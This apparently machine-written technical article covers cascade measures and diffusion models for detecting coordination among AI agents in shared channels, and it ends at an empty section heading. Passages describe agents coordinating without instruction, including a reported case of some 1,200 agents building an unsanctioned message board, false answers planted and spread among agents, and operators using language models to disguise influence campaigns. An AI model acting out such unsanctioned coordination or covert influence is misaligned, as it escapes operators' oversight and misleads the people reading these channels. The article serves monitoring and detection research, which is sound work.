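# Cascade depth, reach and duration as signs of coordination among AI agents in shared channels

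## Cascades in shared agent channels and how they are measured

When several AI agents post in a shared channel, a message from one can spread to the others, like a rumour among people. This spread is called a cascade. An agent is a language model that reads messages and acts or posts without a person approving each step, and a shared channel is a chat room, board or page that every participating agent can read and write. Researchers have studied cascades among people for years, mostly on Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral compared the depth, size and shape of about 126,000 Twitter cascades to learn how false stories travel. The same measurements might help an observer notice agents that are coordinating or have begun to answer one another endlessly.

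Suppose eight agents look after a company's servers and share a chat room. At 9:00 one agent posts that the customer database is corrupt. By 9:07 the other seven have posted the same claim in their own words, one a minute. The log records the name, time and text of each post, so an observer can tell how many accounts made the claim and how long the episode lasted. The observer can't tell from the log whether any agent made the claim because another had, since all eight may have read the same faulty monitoring page.

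Researchers have built shared channels much like this one. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with open internet access for about twelve weeks and recorded their conversations on Discord, a chat service. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation of an organisation with one disloyal insider, placed 100 agents in five channels modelled on the workplace chat service Slack. At each time step, every agent read the recent posts in the channels it could access and wrote one message.

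### Exposure, adoption and the cascade tree

An agent adopts a message when it first repeats, endorses or acts on a message it has seen. An exposure occurs each time an agent sees that another agent has adopted a message. The two standard models of diffusion, the independent cascade model and the threshold model, predict adoptions from exposures, but most logs record only posts.

Agents may not read every message sent to them, so counting sent messages can overestimate exposure. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that propagate from agent to agent. In its experiments, the software normally inserts each new message into the recipient's prompt, so the recipient cannot miss it. In a second version, the recipient gets only a notice and must call a tool to fetch the text. Some messages may go unread in the second version, but a log of sent messages would look the same in both.

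An agent can also be exposed to another agent's output without adopting it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a small store of named entries. Each agent's prompt presented the store as its own scratch space, but all four shared it. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the second value overwrote the first. The agent that had saved 52 read back the other agent's 77, noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52.

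A cascade is the tree of adoptions that starts from one message, or the tree of replies if the data consist of replies. Each later message is attached to its parent, the message that prompted it. One claim can start several trees. Vosoughi and colleagues count a rumour that ten people tweet separately, and that nobody retweets, as ten cascades of size one. If the eight server agents each took the claim from the monitoring page, the claim did not spread between them, and the room holds eight cascades of size one.

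Measuring the shape of a cascade therefore depends on identifying each post's parent, which analysts have to infer on most platforms. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, inferred parents for about a billion cascades on Twitter. For each person who posted an item, they chose as the parent the followed account that had posted it most recently. Many users named their source, and the inferred parent was right in about 95% of those cases. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, had to make a similar correction because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author. If one user retweets a post and another retweets it through the first, the data show two direct retweets instead of a chain.

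Neither convention works well in a shared channel. Every agent there in effect follows every other, so the most-recent-source rule turns any run of similar posts into one long chain, while crediting the original author turns the same run into a set of direct responses. The measured depth would therefore reflect the choice of rule. Recorded reply links are better evidence, though they show only which message an agent answered, not what else it had read.

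### Two trees of eight messages

Suppose the server room does record reply links. The seven later messages could all reply to the first, which gives a star, or each could reply to the one just before it, which gives a chain. The authors, times and texts are the same in both cases.

| Measure | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: steps in the longest path from the first message to a later one | 1 | 7 |
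| Maximum breadth: most messages at any one level below the first | 7 | 1 |
| Reach: distinct agents that adopt | 7 | 7 |
| Duration: time from first message to last | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Structural virality: average distance between all pairs of messages | 1.75 | 3 |

Reach excludes agents that only saw the message and the author of the first post, who had nothing to adopt. Vosoughi and colleagues instead report size, which includes that author and would be 8 for both trees.

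Goel and colleagues introduced structural virality to separate a broadcast, in which many people take an item from one source, from person-to-person spread over many generations. For a tree T of n messages, with d(i, j) the number of steps between messages i and j, the formula is

ν(T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j).

Eight messages form 28 pairs. In the star, 7 pairs consist of the first message and a reply, one step apart, and the other 21 consist of two replies, two steps apart. The distances total 49, so the average is 49/28, or 1.75. In the chain, 7 pairs are one step apart, 6 are two steps apart, and so on down to a single pair seven steps apart. These distances total 84, so the average is 84/28, or 3. For n messages, the average is 2 − 2/n in a star, which stays below 2 however many agents reply, and (n + 1)/3 in a chain, which keeps rising with the chain's length.

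Depth is simpler to compute than structural virality, but a single long branch can determine it. For example, a post might receive 92 direct replies that go no further and one chain of seven messages. This tree of 100 messages has a depth of 7, the same as the pure chain of eight, although almost every participant answered the original post. Its structural virality is about 2.38, close to that of a star. Structural virality can also mislead. Goel and colleagues note that two large broadcasts joined by a single long path score high, though few people would call the result viral. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, report breadth, depth and structural virality together. They interpret high breadth or low structural virality as a sign of direct reposting, and high depth or high structural virality as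 a sign of multistep spread.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, found almost no relation between how long a cascade lasts and how deep it runs. Across some 3.7 million retweets, the correlation between the time since the original tweet and the number of steps from it was −0.016. A cascade's growth over time is also a poor guide to its structure. Goel and colleagues point out that advertising and mass media can produce an S-shaped rise in total adoptions (slow at first, then fast, then level), which analysts have often taken as evidence of contagion. Among the cascades they drew for comparison, the least and the most structurally viral had almost identically shaped growth curves.

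Repeated replies by the same agents can distort comparisons between agent and human cascades. If two agents had taken turns writing the whole eight-message chain, the reply tree would still have a depth of 7 and a structural virality of 3, but reach would fall to 1, since only one agent besides the author took part. Vosoughi and colleagues count a step only when a new user retweets, so by their rule this exchange would have a depth of 1. Comparing the reply depth of agent conversations with the published Twitter figures would therefore make some long exchanges between a few agents look viral.

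### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of pages and accounts that work together "to mislead people about who they are and what they're doing". The company, now called Meta, has since revised the rule several times. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

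Every version requires that the accounts act together and that they deceive others about who they are. A log can help show whether accounts act together, but it is seldom enough to determine whether they are deceptive. Di Marco and colleagues could not establish from their data which accounts were authentic, so they use a weaker label, "coordinated behaviour", for the cascades they studied from the 2019 British general election. The label means an exceptional similarity in what users do, regardless of who they are.

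The second test is hard to apply to agents, even in principle. A company may run hundreds of agents, label every one as its own and deceive nobody, and those agents may still act in concert in ways that matter. Agents may also collude when no operator wants them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, on a message board that nobody had told them to build. Meta's policy depends on who controls a network and whether they intend to deceive, but OpenAI ran all of these agents and had meant to keep them apart.

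A false identity also presupposes a true one. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that identity is less clearly defined for agents, and that it is unclear whether they will, or should, strictly distinguish themselves from others. Two copies of one model that post under different names could count as two participants or as one participant with two names. The policy was written for people with several accounts and does not cover this case. For agents, it seems more useful to ask what made them act alike and to treat deception as a separate question.

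### Four explanations of the same log

The eight posts about the database could have at least four different histories.

An operator may have told the agents to post the claim, perhaps to frighten the company into taking its service offline, which would be directed coordination. A capable operator can avoid obvious duplicates by having language models word each post differently. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) illustrates this with simulated debates in which each message looks organic and the influence appears only in the overall distribution of opinion. Adding 80 opposing agents raised the proportion of "against" positions by 12.5% in a debate on abortion and by 33.2% in one on capitalism.

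Or the agents may have begun to act together through their own exchanges, without being told to. The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues shows how little this can require. Two of the four agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. With the model gpt-6-astra, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs. The prompt included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", which someone writing it for an ordinary deployment would not think of as an instruction to coordinate. When the researchers removed that sentence, the figure fell to 1 in 50.

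The third possibility is a common response, in which the agents acted alike because they share a model, a prompt, a source or a schedule, and none influenced another. The two agents that chose the name "eighth_term" are an example. Each had the task of finding the eighth term of a sequence, and each picked the obvious label. A shared schedule can also make timing coincide. The agents in *OpenLife* wake on a timer called a heartbeat, and agents on matching timers would post in bursts even if they couldn't see each other's posts.

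Last, the agents may be in a runaway exchange, triggering one another's messages with no natural stopping point. One agent posts the claim, a second confirms it, the first acknowledges the confirmation, and each acknowledgement prompts another reply. Common software settings encourage this. In *Mind Viruses*, every delivered message includes an automatic reminder of how to respond, and each agent has ten turns. The duration of such an exchange may reflect the turn limit more than any interest in the subject.

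Researchers who study human networks have long faced the problem of how far observation alone can separate these histories. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when unobserved traits shape both who is linked to whom and how people behave, no amount of observational data can isolate the effect of influence without strong further assumptions. Anyone who sees only the log of a channel filled with copies of one model faces much the same difficulty.

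Operators, however, have two advantages over researchers who study human friendship. They know each agent's model, prompt and schedule, so they can check for shared traits. They can also intervene, blocking one agent's influence to see whether another's behavior changes. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by replacing the shared store with a private one for each agent, keeping the interface identical. They had built two independent versions of the experiment. With the shared store, both agents in a pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they never did. This shows that information passed between the agents, but an outsider could not learn from it whether somebody had ordered them to share it.

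That limit matters most for assigned teamwork, which is harmless and which a detector must not flag. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes systems in which each agent has an assigned role and protocols guide the interaction from open-ended settings in which researchers wait to see what structure emerges. Systems of the first kind coordinate by design. If the company's emergency procedure requires every server agent to confirm an alert by repeating it, the eight posts form a star with a reach of 7, and the agents have acted as intended. The mechanism is the same as in directed coordination, because in both cases somebody told the agents to act together. The difference is whether the people responsible for the channel know and approve, which cannot be measured from the tree. A detector has to get that information from another source, such as a register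 of teams and their procedures, and then check whether a cascade departs from what those procedures would produce.

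## The independent cascade and threshold models

To judge whether a cascade is unusual, an observer has to know what ordinary spread looks like, which is usually described with one of two models. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one separate chance to convert each contact. In the threshold model, an agent adopts once enough of its contacts have adopted. Both are easiest to analyse on a sparse network, where each agent reads only a small fraction of the others. Some of the results change in a shared channel where every agent reads every post.

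### One chance per contact

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, set out the independent cascade model as a process in discrete steps:

1. One or more agents adopt at the start.
2. An agent that adopts at step t gets a single chance to convert each contact that has not yet adopted. It succeeds with probability p, whatever has happened before. The value of p can differ from pair to pair.
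3. If the attempt succeeds, the contact adopts at step t + 1. If it fails, the same agent never tries that contact again.
4. The process ends when a step produces no new adopters.

Adoption is permanent in this version. An agent with m contacts that have adopted remains a non-adopter only if all m attempts fail. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so m independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and the agent adopts with probability

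1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.2, the chance of adoption is 20% after one exposure, 49% after three and 67% after five.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if an agent's refusal at one exposure doesn't change its chance of refusing at the next. This independence assumption is easy to violate. Suppose that half the agents never believe a certain message and the other half believe it with probability 0.5 at each exposure. The average chance at the first exposure is 0.25, so the formula predicts that 44% will have adopted after two exposures and 68% after four. The true figures are 38% and 47%, because agents that refuse the first time are more likely than average to be ones that always refuse. Copies of one model may well behave like this, since they are likely to share their reasons for refusing.

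The single-chance rule also matters more than it may seem to. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2001), in *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development*, simulated the spread of a new product among 1,000 consumers with a different rule, under which every earlier adopter exerts influence again in every period. If k people have adopted so far, each remaining person adopts during the next period with probability

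1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)^k,

where q is the chance of being persuaded by any one adopter and e is the chance of being persuaded by an outside source such as advertising. With q = 0.0005 and 500 adopters, word of mouth alone converts 22% of the remaining people in a single period. Under this rule everybody adopts in the end, whereas under the single-chance rule a message can run out of new adopters and stop. Many agent channels may be closer to the repeated version, because agents that reread recent posts, as in *HBEE*, meet the same message several times.

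The outside source in this formula accounts for common responses. When k is 0, people still adopt with probability e, without anyone influencing them. The eight server agents that read the same faulty monitoring page would be a case of large e and no contagion.

### Flipping the coins in advance

When several new adopters share a contact, they can try to convert it in any order. Kempe and colleagues prove that the order doesn't affect who ends up adopting. Each attempt is like flipping a biased coin, and it doesn't matter whether the coin is flipped during the attempt or beforehand, with the result hidden until then. If all the coins are flipped beforehand, each link is either "live", meaning that an attempt along it would succeed, or "blocked". An agent then adopts if and only if a path of live links runs to it from one of the starting agents.

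Reach therefore depends only on which links are live, but depth can also depend on timing. For example, agents B and C both read A's posts, C also reads B's, and all three links are live. A posts a message. If C reads A's post first, B and C both respond to A, and the tree is a star with a depth of 1. If C reads B's repetition first, the tree is a chain with a depth of 2. B and C both adopt in either case. The step-by-step model rules out the chain because A tries both contacts at once. In that model, an agent's depth is always the length of the shortest live path to it. Real agents read at different times, so the observed tree may be deeper.

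### Early spread as a branching process

On a sparse network, early adopters rarely share contacts, so the adopters descended from one hardly interfere with those descended from another. The cascade grows like a family tree, a pattern called a branching process. Its main parameter is the reproduction number R, the average number of further adopters that one early adopter produces. If each adopter has 40 contacts that have not seen the message, and each contact adopts with probability 0.02, then R is 0.8.

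The first message produces R adopters on average, these produce R² between them, and so on, with an average of R^d at level d. When R is below 1, the levels add up to a mean size of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

For R = 0.8 the mean size is 5. This includes the first message, so the mean reach is 4.

The same averages limit the chance that a cascade reaches a given depth. A cascade reaches depth d only if it has at least one message at that level. Since the number of messages there is a whole number, the chance that it is 1 or more cannot exceed its average, R^d. For R = 0.8 and d = 5, the limit is 0.33.

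The exact probability depends on how much adopters vary. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, use a standard method to calculate it. Let f(x) be the sum of q₀ + q₁x + q₂x² + …, where q with subscript n is the probability that an adopter produces exactly n more. The chance that level d is empty is then f applied to the chance that level d − 1 is empty, starting from 0 at level 0. When many contacts each have a small chance of adopting, the number of new adopters follows a Poisson distribution, for which f(x) = e^(R(x − 1)), and the calculation gives these values:

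| R | Mean size | Upper limit on the chance of reaching depth 5 | Exact chance (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Individual cascades vary a great deal around these means. With R = 0.8 and Poisson numbers of adopters, 45% of first messages get no adopters, while the standard deviation of the size is 10, twice the mean. Luo, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, give the exact probability that such a cascade contains s messages:

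(sR)^(s − 1) e^(−sR) / s!

By this formula, about 4% of cascades with R = 0.8 have 25 messages or more. A channel with several hundred first messages a day would produce cascades this large every day, without coordination or any change in how readily the agents adopt. At R = 1, the probability of a cascade of s messages falls off only as s^(−3/2), and the mean size is infinite.

### Average depth and structural virality

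Gleeson and colleagues also derive two averages that describe the shape of a tree. What they call the average depth of a tree is the mean number of steps from the first message, taken over all the messages in the tree. It is smaller than the depth of the longest path, which they call the lifetime. If the first message follows the same distribution as the later ones, the expected average depth is

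∫₀¹ h f′(h) / [f(h) − h f′(h)] dh.

When the numbers of adopters follow a Poisson distribution, this equals ln(1/(1 − R))/R − 1, which is 1.01 when R is 0.8. The longest path in these trees averages about 1.9 steps.

Under the same assumption, and writing f for f(h), the expected structural virality is

2 ∫₀¹ f (f − h)(f f′ + h f f″ − h f′²) / (f − h f′)³ dh.

The formula in the July 2020 version of the paper lacks the factor of 2. Without it, a tree of two messages would score one half, although the distance between them is 1. Lone messages count as 0 here. With R = 0.8 and a Poisson number of adoptions per message, trees with at least one adoption have an average structural virality of about 2.2. A star always scores below 2, so agents that adopt independently can easily produce trees that look more "viral" than a broadcast.

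Both averages rise slowly with R. In the Poisson case, raising R from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the mean size from 5 to 100, but the expected average depth only from 1.01 to 3.65. Gleeson and colleagues show that both averages grow logarithmically as R approaches 1 whenever the variance in the number of new adopters is finite. If a few adopters have audiences so large that the variance is infinite, the averages stay finite even at R = 1. Average depth is therefore a weak signal of how close a population is to the point where cascades can grow without limit, and it is weakest where a few accounts have most of the readers.

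Two collections of Twitter cascades provided real trees for comparison. One held 7,736 cascades about the 2015 Irish referendum on same-sex marriage, and the other held 39,547 cascades of shared web links.

| | Irish referendum | Shared links |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number in the stable generations | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Average depth, predicted | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Average depth, measured | 0.90 | 1.34 |
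| Structural virality, predicted | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Structural virality, measured | 1.47 | 1.77 |

The agreement is good, but Gleeson and colleagues had fitted the distribution of new adopters to the same cascades. The comparison supports the idea that adopters produce new adopters in much the same way at every level of the tree after the first, but it does not confirm the independent cascade model in particular. When the researchers derived the distribution from the follower network instead, a model with the same p for everyone fitted worse than a "limited attention" model, in which a user who follows twice as many accounts is half as likely to retweet any given message.

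Estimates of the reproduction number, R, also depend on which part of the tree an analyst uses. Luo and colleagues studied reposts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, about a talent show, a self-defence case and a film. In the generations where R had stabilised, it averaged 0.69, 0.57 and 0.75. Averaged over every repost, it was only 0.25, 0.18 and 0.18, which means that early reposts, the bulk of the data, produced far fewer further reposts than later ones. The original posts, though, drew many more reposts than anything that followed. A single R would misdescribe these trees, and an observer who estimated it from early reposts would not expect the deeper cascades.

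### Granovetter's crowd

Threshold models drop the independent cascade model's assumption that the fifth adopter has the same chance of success as the first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that must join before that person will. He applies the idea to rumours too, since some people need to hear a story from more than one source before they believe it enough to repeat it.

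His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would have a threshold low enough to follow, and the riot would end with one rioter.

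In general, let F(x) be the proportion of people whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the proportion who have joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold has been met joins at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the second, F(1%) is 1%, and it stops.

Reach, counted as adopters other than the instigator, falls from 99 to 0 because one person's threshold rose by one. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Likewise, if agents follow threshold rules, neither a huge cascade nor a quiet channel shows how willing most of them were to adopt, because a small edit to one agent's prompt could make the difference between the two.

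Depth is also hard to define in threshold models. The person with threshold 50 joined because of 50 other people, no single one of whom is the parent, so the shape of the tree would again depend on the rule for choosing parents. The number of steps before the last person joins is a better measure, and it gives the riot a depth of 99.

### Random thresholds and the shape of the adoption curve

Observers rarely know an agent's threshold, so the linear threshold model of Kempe and colleagues draws each one at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each contact w of agent v has a weight b, which represents w's influence on v, and the weights of all v's contacts add up to 1 or less. The process is deterministic after the draw, and each agent adopts as soon as the total weight of its contacts that have adopted is at least its threshold.

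The linear threshold model can also be described using live links. Each agent picks at most one of its contacts, choosing each with a probability equal to that contact's weight, and the link from the chosen contact is the only live link into the agent. An agent adopts if a path of live links leads to it from a starting agent. The two descriptions agree because the probability that a random threshold lies below the total weight of the contacts that have adopted equals that weight, as does the probability that the agent picked one of them. Kempe and colleagues prove that the descriptions agree for the whole network, even if it has loops. In the independent cascade model, by contrast, several live links can lead into the same agent because each link has its own coin flip.

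They also show how to convert any threshold model into a cascade model in which p depends on who has already tried. Let f(S) be the probability that an agent adopts when the set S of its contacts has adopted. If those contacts have all failed, one more contact u succeeds with probability

[f(S with u added) − f(S)] / [1 − f(S)].

For an agent with four equally influential contacts, the linear threshold model makes this 1/4 for the first contact, 1/3 for the second, 1/2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. Each refusal makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. In the independent cascade model the value stays at p throughout. The models therefore differ in the adoption curve they predict, meaning the probability of adoption when m of an agent's k contacts have adopted:

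| Contacts that have adopted, out of 4 | Independent cascade, p = 0.25 | Linear threshold, equal weights | Fixed threshold of two contacts | Only listen once, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column shows another model from Kempe and colleagues, in which an agent responds to the first contact that tries to convert it and ignores the rest. This would suit an agent that judges a claim once and keeps its answer. All the models except the fixed threshold give the same result after one exposure, so observing agents that have seen only one adopter cannot distinguish them. Experimenters have to vary the number of adopters each agent sees, as several have done with language model agents.

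Even a full curve may not show whether individual agents behave randomly if it averages over different agents. If a quarter of the agents need one adopter, a quarter need two, a quarter need three and a quarter need four, their average curve is exactly that of the linear threshold model, although no individual agent behaves randomly. Repeated trials with the same agent would show whether its behavior is random.

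### When one adopter can set off a global cascade

In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), Duncan Watts studied agents that adopt when a fixed fraction of their contacts have adopted, and asked when a single adopter can set off a cascade across a large random network. The answer follows from the branching argument. Early in the cascade, an agent almost never has more than one contact that has adopted. An agent with k contacts will respond to one adopter only if its threshold is 1/k or less, and Watts calls such agents vulnerable.

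Let p(k) be the proportion of agents with k contacts, v(k) the proportion of those that are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability k p(k)/z, because agents with more contacts are at the end of more links. If that agent is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its other k − 1 contacts. The average number of new vulnerable adopters per adopter is therefore the sum of k(k − 1) v(k) p(k)/z over all k, and a global cascade is possible when

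Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) / z > 1.

This is the requirement that R exceed 1, counting only vulnerable agents. Once a cascade has spread through them, agents with more contacts may have several adopters among those contacts and adopt too.

If every agent adopts once a fifth of its contacts have, agents with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable. If links also form at random, the number of contacts per agent follows a Poisson distribution. Global cascades are then possible with an average of four contacts, where the sum is 1.73, but not with an average of six, where it is 0.91. The extra contacts prevent the cascade because each adopter makes up a smaller fraction of its neighbours' contacts. In an independent cascade on the same network with p = 0.25, going from four contacts to six would raise R from 1 to 1.5. Adding contacts can therefore help or hinder spread, depending on whether agents respond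 to each adopter separately or to the fraction of their contacts that have adopted.

### Simple and complex contagion

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish contagions by the number of sources they require. A contagion is simple if contact with one adopter can be enough, as with a cold or the score of a football match, and complex if an agent needs contact with at least two different adopters. A disease with a low p is still simple, even though it may take many encounters to catch, because all of them can be with the same person and the first may suffice. Centola and Macy list credibility as one reason people might wait for a second source, since hearing a surprising story from different people makes it less likely that one of them invented it.

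They also distinguish thresholds that are counts from thresholds that are fractions. Contacts that haven't adopted don't affect a count threshold, but they make a fractional threshold, as in Watts's model, harder to reach. A threshold of one adopter among 8 contacts is the same fraction as six among 48, but only the first, which needs only one adopter, is a simple contagion.

Clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be in contact with each other, affects simple and complex contagions differently. In a simple contagion, a link between two agents that have both seen the message does little to spread it. If p is 0.2, the first attempt on an agent adds 0.2 to the expected number of adopters, but a second adds only 0.16, because there is a 0.2 chance that the first succeeded. A complex contagion depends on this overlap between contacts, because an agent can't adopt until two of its contacts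 have.

Whether a message spreads better on a ring or a random network depends on how many of an agent's contacts must adopt before it does. Suppose 1,000 agents stand in a circle, each in contact with the two nearest agents on either side, and each adopts once two of its contacts have. If two neighbours adopt, the next agent in each direction has both as contacts and adopts too. The same then happens to the agents after those, and the message travels all the way round in 499 steps. If each agent instead has four random contacts, two neighbouring adopters will almost never share a third contact, so the message stops with them. If one adopter were enough, the message would spread faster on the random network, where a single starter would need fewer than about a dozen steps to reach everyone, compared with 250 on the ring.

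A few random links are enough to speed up a simple contagion on the ring. Centola and Macy show that a complex one needs a "wide bridge", several links between the same two neighbourhoods. For a contagion that needs *a* sources, the bridge must contain *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, which is three when *a* is 2. Three links placed at random have almost no chance of forming such a bridge in a large ring. Moving existing links to create the random ones can also stop the contagion from spreading locally, because with four contacts per agent the ring's own bridges contain exactly three links, the minimum when *a* is 2.

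### Depth, reach and duration on a sparse network

The models give different predictions for a message that starts with one agent on a large, sparse network without clustering:

| | Independent cascade, R below 1 | Independent cascade, R above 1 | Every agent needs two adopted contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | R/(1 − R) on average, with wide variation | Either small or a substantial share of the network | 0 |
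| Depth | Chance of reaching depth d is at most R^d | For large cascades, grows with the logarithm of the number of agents | 0 |
| Duration in steps | Same as depth | Same as depth | 0 |

Even when R is above 1, chance decides whether a cascade grows or dies out. If the number of new adopters each adopter produces follows a Poisson distribution with R = 1.5, 42% of cascades die out early, and on a random network the rest reach about 58% of the agents. An observer would see many small cascades and some very large ones, with few in between. Fractional thresholds give a similar split if the network meets Watts's condition, and only small cascades if it does not.

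Clustering changes the last column most. On the ring, two starters converted the other 998 agents, one at a time in each direction. A complex contagion on a clustered network can therefore produce a very deep cascade with few adopters at each step. Its reach grows with its depth, whereas a long exchange between two agents gets deeper without reaching any more agents.

The models are least informative about duration. Both advance in steps of no set length, so duration can only be counted in steps, which makes it the same as depth. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel found almost no correlation between the two in real retweets, so a step does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. Predicting duration in minutes requires an added rule for how long each agent waits before it responds. Luo and colleagues note that their model would have to become a continuous-time branching process if complete timestamps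 were available.

For agents, the waiting time may depend mostly on configuration. A chain of five adoptions lasts 50 seconds if each agent replies after ten seconds, and two and a half hours if a timer makes each agent wait half an hour, even when the probability of adoption is the same. A few slow adopters can also determine how long a cascade lasts. In one simulation by Goldenberg and colleagues, consumers differed widely in how easily others could influence them. About 82% had adopted after 30 periods, but adoptions by the rest continued for more than 200 periods.

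## What the models predict when every agent reads every post

In a shared channel, every agent is in contact with every other, so one post exposes all the members. Epidemiologists have studied this fully connected case of the independent cascade model since the 1920s as the Reed–Frost model. The worked examples below apply that model and the threshold model to agent channels. Their figures are original calculations unless a source is named.

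### Independent cascades in one channel

An adopter in a channel of N agents has N − 1 contacts, so the reproduction number is

R = p(N − 1).

*Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, uses this definition for computer worms in a fully connected network. It proves that when R is below 1, the mean size of an outbreak from one source is at most 1/(1 − R), the same value as on a sparse network, but R now grows with membership. With p = 0.05, the eight server agents have an R of 0.35, and a claim by one of them spreads to fewer than one other agent on average. R is 1 with 21 agents and about 50 with 1,000, even though the agents are no more credulous. *Recursive contact tracing in Reed-Frost epidemic models* (2021) notes that the size and duration of outbreaks depend sensitively on the product of p and N. An observer who learned what was normal in a small channel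 would therefore raise false alarms in a large one.

The cascade can be followed step by step. If s agents have not yet adopted and i agents adopted in the last step, each of the s agents resists all i attempts with probability (1 − p)^i. The average number of new adopters is therefore

s × [1 − (1 − p)^i].

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the first message converts about 50 of the other 999 agents. Each of the remaining 949 then reads posts from 50 new adopters and resists them all with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so about 876 adopt in the second step. The last 73 agents read posts from those 876, and the chance that any of them does not adopt is negligible. The cascade reaches everyone at a depth of 3, even though each post has only a 5% chance of converting a given reader.

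A lower p gives a smaller reach but a much deeper tree. The table follows the average numbers for 1,000 agents, apart from its first row, which uses the branching process:

| p | R | Reach | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.8 | About 4 on average | About 2 on average |
| 0.002 | 2 | About 800, if the cascade takes off | About 16 |
| 0.005 | 5 | About 990, if the cascade takes off | About 7 |
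| 0.05 | 50 | 999 | 3 |

When R is 2, the number of new adopters peaks at about 150 in the ninth step and falls below one only in the seventeenth. Depth is therefore greatest at moderate values of R. A tree three steps deep could come from a message that almost everyone ignored or from one that everyone adopted, and an observer needs to know the tree's reach to tell which.

The reach in the table comes from an equation that Draief and colleagues give for large networks. The final share g of agents that adopt satisfies g + e^(−gR) = 1, which for R = 2 gives g = 0.80. The chance that a single first message takes off is also 0.80. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, calculated the corresponding chances for groups of up to a few hundred. For R = 1.2 and one infected person among 32 others, the outbreak stayed small with probability 0.70. With two infected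 people at the start, the probability fell to 0.39. If first messages in a channel behave the same way and arrive independently, about three in ten will take off, and those need not differ in content from the ones that fail. The channel will then see an average of 3.4 first messages up to and including the one that starts the first large cascade.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false answer with one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and varied how many of the others each agent had as contacts. The average number of agents that adopted the answer in the first step rose from 0.67 with two contacts to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with all five, while the share of exposed agents that adopted it stayed at one third. The formula R = p(N − 1) predicts this pattern.

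The later steps did not follow the independent cascade model. With p = 1/3 and six connected agents, the model predicts an average reach of 3.4. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the fully connected agents had an average reach of 1.67 and a depth of 1. Depth could not exceed 1 because the software asked each agent only once, when it was first exposed, and in a fully connected group the first message exposes everyone. The agents' decisions were also far from random. Their prompts stated how reliable each source was, and they followed the more reliable one in all 420 decisions, so an agent that had refused would probably have refused again.

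Niu and colleagues also show that R stops growing with the number of contacts if each sender must divide a fixed amount of communication among them. That limit does not apply to a shared channel, where writing a post takes the same effort whether ten agents read it or a thousand.

### Thresholds in one channel

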